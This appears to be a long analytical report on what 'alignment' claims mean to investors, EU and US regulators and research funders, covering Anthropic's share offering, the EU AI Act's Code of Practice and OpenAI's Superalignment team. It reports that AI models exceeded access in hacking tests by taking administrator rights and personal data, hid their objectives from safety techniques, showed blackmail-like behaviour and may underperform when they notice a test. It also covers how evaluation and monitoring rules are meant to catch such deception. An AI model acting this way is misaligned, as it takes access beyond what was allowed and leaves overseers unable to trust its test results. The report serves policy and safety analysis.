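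Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Every claim that a model is the company's "best-aligned" depends on its ability to measure alignment. If that ability declines, a better score could mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at hiding misalignment, and an investor comparing models can't tell which from the score.

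In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. A company that knows of actual incidents is therefore safer disclosing them than saying they "may" happen. Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

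Anthropic also acknowledged a conflict in its business. Its success depends on building the most capable models, but those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Someone who read only these passages could hardly conclude that preference fine-tuning, or anything else, had solved alignment.

### An ordinary business problem?

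Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the press, where Mills had called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating alignment issues as mostly "prosaic", the sort of problem any company might have with a product. In this reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

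The two verdicts differ because Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with other prospectuses but restrained compared with what the company's own staff say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote the essay posted under the name evhub, said in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The State of AI reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks, which is consistent with a chance of one in four or one in a million.

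The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a company a strong reason to mention many risks, but much less reason to say how likely it thinks each one is. Speaking frankly about risks can even add to a company's legal exposure. As Chakravorti noticed, Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

Barkett tests a caveat by asking whether it narrows the claims that follow. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's argument that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The plan relies on the same automated research that Anthropic lists as a danger. The warning is weak by Barkett's test, because Anthropic did not tell investors that it would automate less. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators,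 but wants any broader slowdown in frontier AI development to apply to the whole industry.

OpenAI offers only a partial comparison. In September it was at an earlier stage of preparing to sell shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's website once carried a notice warning investors in its former for-profit arm about returns, advising them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and explaining that the mission came before profit. The notice was much shorter than Anthropic's warning, and it referred to developing safe artificial general intelligence but did not claim that OpenAI's models were aligned.

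### What the SEC has punished

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, acts against companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Delphia had claimed to use AI that drew on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

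Later cases followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had claimed its software removed the need for human order-takers when people were still helping with most orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the authorities, contract workers completed them by hand.

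In all of these cases an investigator could check whether the software existed or who was placing the order, but nobody can check a claim like "aligned with human values" that way. US courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. If a claim is more than puffery, the person suing must still show that it was false or misleading and be able to say what the truth was. A company accused over "aligned" could defend itself with whichever of four respectable meanings of the word its model satisfied.

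Three examples suggest that more specific claims carry more legal risk. The middle column is a forecast based on general principles, including a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

| Claim to investors | Likely treatment in court | What an investor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is aligned with human values" | Probably puffery | That the words had a definite meaning, and that it was false |
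| "This is our best-aligned model" | An opinion | That the company didn't believe it, or hid important evidence against it |
| "Destructive actions fell to 0.8% in our tests" | A statement of fact | That the tests gave a different figure, or that the company rigged them |

Kirk and colleagues want developers to specify what they align a model to and who judges it. Those details would help readers, but they would also make the claim easier to disprove in court, so companies have an incentive to describe alignment to investors as vaguely as possible.

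Consumer law can be stricter about vague terms. In the Tesla case, a California judge found that the ambiguity of "Autopilot" misled buyers. The vagueness of "aligned" could in principle help an AI company defeat a shareholder lawsuit but cause it to lose a case brought by a consumer regulator.

Goldman Sachs shareholders sued the bank, arguing that statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" had kept its share price too high while it concealed conflicts of interest. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic such statements were when deciding whether they had affected the price. Two years later an appeals court refused to let the shareholders sue as a group. "Aligned with human values" is about as generic, so investors who blamed that phrase for their losses would probably face the objection that it was too vague to have affected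 the share price.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Some critics think Anthropic's reputation for safety has influenced investors, regardless of how courts would view it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They wrote that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and "is not a safe AI company".

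In more detailed charges reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety alleged that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage despite warning about it, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described a "disconnect" between Anthropic's branding and its conduct.

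The signatories are an odd mix. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research on human feedback and AI safety came up earlier, also signed. Others run AI companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Such motives wouldn't make the charges wrong, and the dropped commitments are documented.

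The charge about investors is the hardest to support. Anthropic clearly presents safety as part of its identity. On the cover of the prospectus, it describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and calls this structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. But the signatories offered no evidence that anyone bought shares because of this branding. They also did not use the word "alignment". They targeted the company's overall reputation, which comes from its research, policies and warnings, and only in small part from the name of a training method.

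Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed part of the subject on the first day of trading, although the Associated Press report, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), does not present his remarks as a reply to the statement. He called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company" and compared Anthropic to a driver who could now go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 while working out how to do it safely. The critics would answer that 90 is still faster than the driver's earlier speed of 60.

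Shareholders have limited power to change how fast Anthropic moves. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. An investor who pays extra for a careful company is therefore trusting the founders and trustees to stay careful. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

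### What business customers pay for

Investors might value alignment indirectly, because customers do. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its records wants the agent to do what it was told and leave everything else alone, which most customers would call "reliability". Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, reports that the risks in the prospectus include irreversible changes to code and unwarranted changes to data. These are failures of alignment in the narrow sense of following a user's intent, and a customer would notice them quickly.

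In its September sales pitch, Anthropic instead stressed that its new models would trigger safeguards less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity. OpenAI was more cautious, warning at the same time that safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Axios observed that Anthropic, the company known for safety, was making the more commercial pitch. Fewer false alarms are an improvement and need not make a model less safe. Still, Anthropic evidently believed that customers wanted to hear about fewer interruptions.

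They also cared about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the head of one technology company, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's prospectus used the same word for a different risk, the possible end of humanity. A survey by the consultancy Bain found that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies had cut costs by less than 10% with AI.

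Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing power and customers moving to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had described Opus 4.8's alignment profile as similar to that of its "best-aligned" model. If Mowshowitz is right, a good alignment assessment was not enough to make people like the product.

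A reputation for restraint can also lose a company sales. In February Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned shareholders of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ends, and of customers delaying purchases or going elsewhere. The dispute is about who may use a model and for what, which Christiano distinguished from alignment, but investors don't need that distinction to count lost contracts.

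### How the share sale went

Anthropic first planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion. According to Forlini's *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (2026), that was less than experts had expected earlier in the year. Strong demand then pushed the price to $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history.

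Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US share indexes hit seven-month lows at the same time, so the shares closed above their IPO price in a falling market.

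Investors bought despite ninety pages of warnings and a statement signed by Nobel laureates. The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid otherwise. Some analysts expected an effect. Lim reports that investors might soon demand a higher risk premium from AI companies, meaning a larger return to compensate for danger. A higher required return reduces what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $39 today to an investor who wants 10% a year, and about $35 to one who wants 11%. If all of Anthropic's profits were that far away, one extra percentage point would take almost 9% off its value, or about $130 billion at the offer price.

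James Ooi of the broker Tiger Brokers told Lim that over the long term the disclosures were "more of a boon than a bane", because they showed that the managers understood the risks and had committed to balancing profit with safety. Another analyst said that the disclosures made the company more accountable. These comments are the clearest evidence that people who advise investors gave safety some weight, and they show how a warning can reassure. But the analysts were praising candour about danger, and none of them said that Anthropic's training had removed the danger.

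### Alignment, reliability or growth?

Growth explains more of Anthropic's value than any other factor. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, Ro (2026) writes that a company's value depends mainly on what people expect it to earn, and reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from fewer than 100 to 1,900. Damodaran sorts the contents of the prospectus into revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment, and operating and regulatory risk. Alignment is not a separate category, so it could affect the valuation only through one of these, for instance if an accident drove customers away or led to new rules.

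Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and its value had risen by more than half by the time of the sale. In between, its models attacked strangers' computers, the company raised its own rating of alignment risk, and one of its senior scientists talked publicly about extinction. When third-quarter revenue showed growth of 45% in three months, a modest disappointment, the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4%, by Mowshowitz's reckoning. There is no comparable figure for investors' reaction to any of the bad news about alignment.

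Reliability probably contributed to the growth, since businesses don't spend millions on software that regularly damages their files. To that extent, investors did pay for alignment with users' intent, whether or not they called it that. They had much less reason to pay for the absence of dangerous goals, even if they fully understood the problem, because shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares. If a model caused $10 trillion of damage, Anthropic's owners could lose their $1.75 trillion, and other people would bear most of the rest. The share price will therefore tend to understate the value of avoiding dangerous goals.

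The name could still have influenced investors indirectly, if they expected it to make other people trust the company. Damodaran had argued before the filing that investors would "price" Anthropic on popular measures such as annualised revenue rather than value it on its likely cash flows. That would make other buyers' opinions matter more. But none of the analysts or critics identified an investor who reasoned this way.

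Now that the shares trade daily, researchers could look for an effect directly by checking how the price moves when Anthropic publishes good or bad alignment results. If the price typically moves 3% a day for unrelated reasons, they would need about 70 announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic also tends to publish its alignment results on the day it launches a more capable model, when most investors will be paying attention to the model.

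## What do laws and regulators mean by alignment, and do they rely on it?

Shareholders would bear only a small part of the damage from a dangerous model, so protecting everyone else falls largely to governments. None of the main rules adopted since 2023 excuses a model from tests just because its maker says it is aligned. But lawmakers have used "alignment" to mean both an unsolved danger and a routine stage of training, and one official form makes preference fine-tuning sound like a remedy for that danger.

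### A danger that 28 countries recognised

At the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of deliberate misuse of advanced AI and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments said these issues arise partly because nobody fully understands what advanced AI models can do.

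In this sentence, alignment is something that may fail. The governments didn't say whose intent they meant, but they correctly listed misuse as a separate danger, since a model that perfectly follows its user's intent gives no protection against a user who intends harm. They also didn't endorse any training method. They wanted companies to ensure safety through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures".

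People who worried about AI takeover were moderately pleased. On an effective altruism forum, one reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+", noting that it mentioned catastrophic harm but not takeover or extinction. A news article, *What is the Bletchley Declaration from UK's Global AI Safety Summit* (Das, 2023), opened by reporting that leaders had resolved to regulate AI in a way that "aligns AI systems with human intent". They had agreed only that a failure of such alignment might be dangerous.

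The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same phrase. In the official text, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "alignment with human intent" appears in a list of risks that "international approaches" have identified, alongside biological weapons and hacking. Recitals give the reasoning behind a law. They "do not bind on their own", but courts and authorities use them to interpret the binding articles, according to the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

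### A training step in the same law

The Act's annexes use "alignment" differently, to mean something engineers do to a model before releasing it. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the technical documents that makers of general-purpose models must keep. Makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also describe their adversarial testing and any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

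Suppose a company has trained a reward model on 200,000 human comparisons and used it to improve a chatbot. The company can describe this work as "alignment" and meet that item in Annex XI, because the item requires a detailed description, not proof that the training worked. It must still assess whether people could lose control of the model, the danger in recital 110. Its description of the reward model doesn't show whether they could, but an official reading quickly might think it does because both concern "alignment".

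A lawyer could defend the Act by pointing out that ordinary words often name both a process and its result. "Education" can mean twelve years of school or what a person learned there, and employers don't assume that everyone who attended school can do algebra. This defence is reasonable as long as the people reading the documents know which sense applies. But an employer can test an applicant's algebra, while there is no agreed test for alignment with human values.

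### The sample answer

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help companies comply with the Act, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for documenting a model, with a sample answer about how a company trained it.

The imaginary company first trains its model to predict the next word, "using the cross-entropy loss", a standard measure of prediction error. It then trains the model on human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". This describes the intended result of the second stage but doesn't give its mathematical objective. Yet under Annex XI, every company covered by these documentation duties must state what its model is "designed to optimise for". For RLHF, an accurate answer would be a reward model's prediction of raters' choices, minus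 a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

This is only sample wording in an optional form, and a company gains no legal advantage by copying it. Still, many companies will stay close to the example. The chapter also uses the industry's term in its most ambitious version, "human values", without saying whose values or how anyone would know whether a model follows them. Regulators are the most likely readers, because the form designates this answer for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and not for businesses that build products on the model.

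### Three of the four meanings

The Code's chapter on safety and security came out on the same day. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list "misalignment with human values" among the possible sources of systemic risk. They also separate it from "misalignment with human intent", which most company announcements do not. Their list of worrying tendencies covers three of the four common meanings of alignment:

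| Meaning of "aligned" | Matching failure in the safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Follows the user's intent | "Misalignment with human intent" |
| Matches raters' preferences | None |
| Shares human values | "Misalignment with human values", such as disregard for fundamental rights |
| Lacks dangerous goals | Harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or "power-seeking" |

The match in the first row is loose, because "human intent" could also include the developer's or the public's. The empty row makes sense, since a model that merely displeases its raters does not threaten public safety. But a company cannot rule out any of the other three failures just by showing that raters like its model.

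Samwald and colleagues mostly avoid the word "alignment" when they discuss remedies. One of their eight examples of a safety measure is "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests", which describes what the engineers do. Oliver and Bommasani direct companies to the safety chapter for the extra documents that Annex XI requires, where they must describe their "safety mitigations". A company that follows the Code can therefore document its training without claiming to have aligned its model.

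The European Commission published an early draft of the Code with a section on "Alignment with EU Principles and Values". This meant only that the Code's measures should be consistent with EU law. Officials often use the word this way, so counting how often "alignment" appears in policy documents would overstate concern about AI.

### What a company must show besides its training

Signing the Code (Samwald and colleagues) is voluntary, but a company that signs must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It may argue that fine-tuning has made its model safe enough, but it must do a good deal of work to support that argument.

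The more a decision depends on a particular safety measure, the more thoroughly that measure must be tested. The tests must include deliberate attacks, such as prompts designed to get past the model's refusals or further training that removes them. Preference fine-tuning needs this kind of test because an attacker who can train the model may be able to undo the fine-tuning.

The Code also requires outsiders to test the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. One example is a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to do what users ask without also training it to refuse. InstructGPT, which OpenAI called "more aligned", was close to this. Under the Code, evaluators would examine a similar version of a modern model to see how dangerous it is without its safeguards.

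Companies must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The chapter's definition of deception includes noticing a test and deliberately doing badly on it. A similar problem arises with Anthropic's recent models, which more often voice suspicion that they are being tested. Test results must also be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, so good behaviour in an obviously artificial exercise isn't enough to meet the required standard.

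The company sends its findings to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally before it puts the model on sale. The report must justify the decision to proceed, name the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must also describe the limits of the safety measures, such as when training on bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues also described this danger.

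The report must also explain how the company wants the model to behave, including its principles, their order of priority and the topics it should refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) compares this requirement with Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which emphasised RLHF and AI feedback but did not mention Constitutional AI. A reader who knows only the name of a training method doesn't know which principles the company applied. The Code's requirement is more useful because it gives officials something to check the model's answers against.

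After release, companies must report serious incidents within a set time of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. These deadlines don't depend on the model's alignment scores.

The system has weaknesses. Each company assesses its own risks and judges whether they are acceptable, subject to review by the AI Office. It may go without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A company could still exaggerate what its training has achieved, but only in a document full of test results that officials can question.

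### Who gets lighter treatment?

Using preference fine-tuning does not by itself exempt a company from the AI Act's requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that makers of systemic-risk models should evaluate them before first putting them on the market, and should conduct and document adversarial tests. The lawmakers made no exception for models that have already been through alignment training.

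Several other things do reduce a company's duties:

| Reason for lighter treatment | What the company gains |
|---|---|
| It signs the Code and follows it | A simpler way to show that it complies with the Act |
| Its model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe | No compulsory outside evaluation, and less reporting |
| It is a small or medium-sized company | Less detailed Model Reports |
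| Its model is less capable than one that anyone can download | No duty under the Code to protect the model from theft |
| Its model is free and open-source, without systemic risk | No duty to keep most technical documents |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company is obeying the law.

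The second comes closest to exempting a model because of its training. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't matter to the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change, including in its safety measures, that would materially increase the risk. A company that left out its usual preference fine-tuning might therefore lose the exemption, but including it would not exempt a more capable model if the gain in ability increased the risk. Models already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the older model without a full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think them unsafe.

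The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but a company may argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. The company could try to cite its alignment training, but this would be a difficult argument to make, because the Act defines systemic risk by a model's high-impact capabilities, and a model that refuses requests still has those capabilities.

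Preference fine-tuning can push a model into the stricter category. Under recital 111, computation used for fine-tuning counts towards the total if the fine-tuning is meant to enhance the model's capabilities. If a company used 9.9 × 10^24 operations in pretraining, another 2%, roughly what RLHF added for InstructGPT, would take the model just over the 10^25 threshold. The company could object that alignment is not meant to enhance capabilities, but this would be awkward if it had advertised its fine-tuning as a way to unlock them.

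The effect of a change also matters more than its name when one company modifies another's model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a modification is substantial if it could significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A business that fine-tunes a model to answer every request can't avoid responsibility by calling the work "alignment".

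California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, follows a similar principle. Whether or not they used RLHF, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

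### What companies told the US Senate

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that GPT-4 was more likely to answer helpfully and truthfully, and to refuse harmful requests, than any other widely used model of similar ability. The claim compared GPT-4's behaviour with that of rival products, much like OpenAI's claim for InstructGPT. Altman proposed that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability, and did not offer GPT-4's behaviour as a reason to avoid regulation.

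Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee in July that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and asked for a testing and auditing regime. Stuart Russell, an early writer on "value alignment", testified at the same hearing.

This testimony may have been self-interested. Critics said at the time that licences would favour established companies, which can afford them more easily than newcomers. A chief executive who asks for regulation may also gain trust that boasting would not, just as clinicians can win support with modest promises. But neither Altman nor Amodei asked senators to accept training as a substitute for tests.

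Four days before Amodei's appearance, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do. They did not promise to align models by any particular method. Several of the dangers they agreed to test for, such as models copying themselves, reappear in recital 110 in very similar words. The companies' list did not include the phrase "alignment with human intent", which the EU's lawmakers seem to have taken from the Bletchley Declaration.

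### Values as a defect and as a duty

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In the order, Trump describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI" and complains that an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because of how its developers had trained it.

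The phrase "aligned with human values" could therefore raise suspicion when a company sells to the US government, because a buyer might ask which values the company had trained into its model. Yet the order still requires training in values, since truthfulness is itself a value. A company that wants a more neutral model would probably ask raters to reward neutral answers, which is preference fine-tuning with different instructions. The dispute is about who gives those instructions, as Kirk and colleagues predicted when they warned that the word "alignment" hides a choice about whose values count.

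The order also told officials to let companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt and specification. The EU's Code requires both. US and EU officials want very different things from AI, but both found a description of a model's intended behaviour more useful than a general assurance that it has good values.

The Chinese government has been much more specific about values. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard of February 2024, developers were to make the safety of a model's output a main measure of quality during training. Companies had to write at least 2,000 test questions and manually check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to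 refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

This makes alignment with values measurable, but only because the state has decided which values matter and which answers are wrong. A model could pass by using a filter or by learning which subjects to avoid. Passing would show compliance with Chinese content rules but little about whether the model has dangerous goals. The Chinese government treats control of advanced AI as an additional problem. The month before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control.

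The UK AI Security Institute defines an aligned model as one that "reliably acts as intended", which doesn't commit the institute to a list of values. A developer can't meet this standard by naming a training method, because someone has to observe how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit, also treats alignment as a tendency in a model's behaviour, and acknowledges that the relevant intentions or values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-wrote the EU's safety chapter, which may be why both documents treat alignment as a tendency to investigate.

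### How do stories about AI reach governments?

A company's name for its training is only one of many ideas about AI that officials encounter. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three broader stories about AI risk, using one manifesto for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen welcomes faster technology as the answer to nearly every problem, and the Distributed AI Research Institute emphasises present injustice and the right not to build harmful systems.

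They compared how each text describes the future, the present social order, the role of science and how much freedom people have to change course. They found that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless everyone adopts the author's remedy. They then looked more briefly at policy in the EU, the UK, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, and found similar assumptions. For example, they criticise the computing threshold that the US government used in a 2023 order for treating the size of a training run as a measure of danger.

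That criticism is fair, since a small model can do harm and a large one may not. But a threshold based on the number of operations used in training has the advantage that a company can't get under it by giving the training a reassuring name.

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the manifestos for their prominence, and one text can't represent everyone in a camp. They describe their survey of governments as brief and selective. The most important gap, which they acknowledge, is that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", whether through lobbying, the media or something else. They suggest interviewing the people involved. Finding the same assumption in a manifesto and a law does not show that lawmakers took it from the manifesto.

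None of the three manifestos contains the story a company tells when it calls its latest model better aligned than the one before. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text, alignment is an unsolved problem that could kill everyone, and in Andreessen's, caution is the enemy. An official could accept either story without believing that RLHF gives a chatbot human values. So although the study shows that researchers can compare policy documents with stories about AI, it does not test whether the industry's use of "aligned" has made any regulator less careful.

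In an older study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They describe a lock-in in which investments require returns and "promises demand fulfillment", which is close to van Lente's finding in the sociology of expectations that promises turn into requirements. But these governments were making promises about AI in general, and they could have made the same promises if preference fine-tuning had never been called "alignment".

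### Reassurance or alarm?

Critics of the name can point to the sample answer in the EU's form, where experts on AI policy wrote that training on preferences is meant "to align the model with human values". A busy official may well assume that it does. A regulator who has read about alignment as a risk will look for evidence that a company has dealt with it, and a section headed "Alignment" in the company's documents can look like that evidence because it uses the same word, even if no one has lied.

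Defenders of the word can cite almost all the other evidence. A few specialists used it in the 2010s for a problem few politicians had heard of, and by 2023 the governments of 28 countries had included it in a joint warning. The EU's Code now lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Samwald and colleagues name misalignment among its causes. Between 2023 and 2025, governments asked for more evidence about alignment as companies claimed more of it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the word had mainly reassured them.

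The word "alignment" alone cannot explain why governments acted. The Bletchley warning also mentions "control", and that word by itself might have worried officials just as much. ChatGPT's success and public warnings from prominent scientists gave governments other reasons to act in 2023. The best argument that the word had only a small effect comes from the Code. It describes fine-tuning in plain terms in one chapter and as alignment with human values in another, but the duty to test the most powerful models is the same under either description.

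Officials still have to apply these written rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, so a public record of decisions has had little time to develop. The AI Office receives full Model Reports, but the public gets at most a summary. If an official accepted "we aligned the model" in place of test results, outsiders would probably not find out.

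## Has the name redirected research money and effort?

Governments can demand evidence about alignment, but researchers have to produce it. Calling preference fine-tuning "alignment" could help or hurt their work. Successful products have made the word familiar, which may help people who study dangerous goals in AI systems raise money. Or companies and grantmakers may fund preference fine-tuning and believe they have funded research on dangerous goals.

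### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made the clearest research promise under the name "alignment" on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to find a way within four years to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI committed to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

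OpenAI justified its Superalignment programme by pointing to the limits of RLHF. It expected that people would not be able to reliably judge the answers of systems much smarter than themselves, so it said its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Eighteen months earlier, the company had called InstructGPT "more aligned" because of RLHF. It may have needed the prefix "super" because it was already using "alignment" to describe its products.

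Unlike the phrase "aligned model", this promise had a deadline, an amount and a standard of success, since OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that the solution worked. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then run it on a vast scale. The team would use AI to help judge tasks too hard for people, search automatically for bad behaviour, and inspect models' internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI described this work as additional to its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

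In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers working on the same problem. The grants were new money for alignment in the older sense, even though OpenAI had done the most to popularise the newer one.

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people. OpenAI would move the team's work into its broader research, according to Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

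Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

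It is less clear than the headlines suggested that OpenAI broke its promise. If it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether this meant 20 units every year, 5 a year, or 1 or 2 a year with most of the total arriving in the fourth year. Even at a steady 5 a year, the team would have received only four or five units by the time it closed, so not coming close to 20 after ten months is weak evidence of a breach. The refused requests are better evidence, and so is the closure, because OpenAI could not deliver the remainder to a team that no longer existed.

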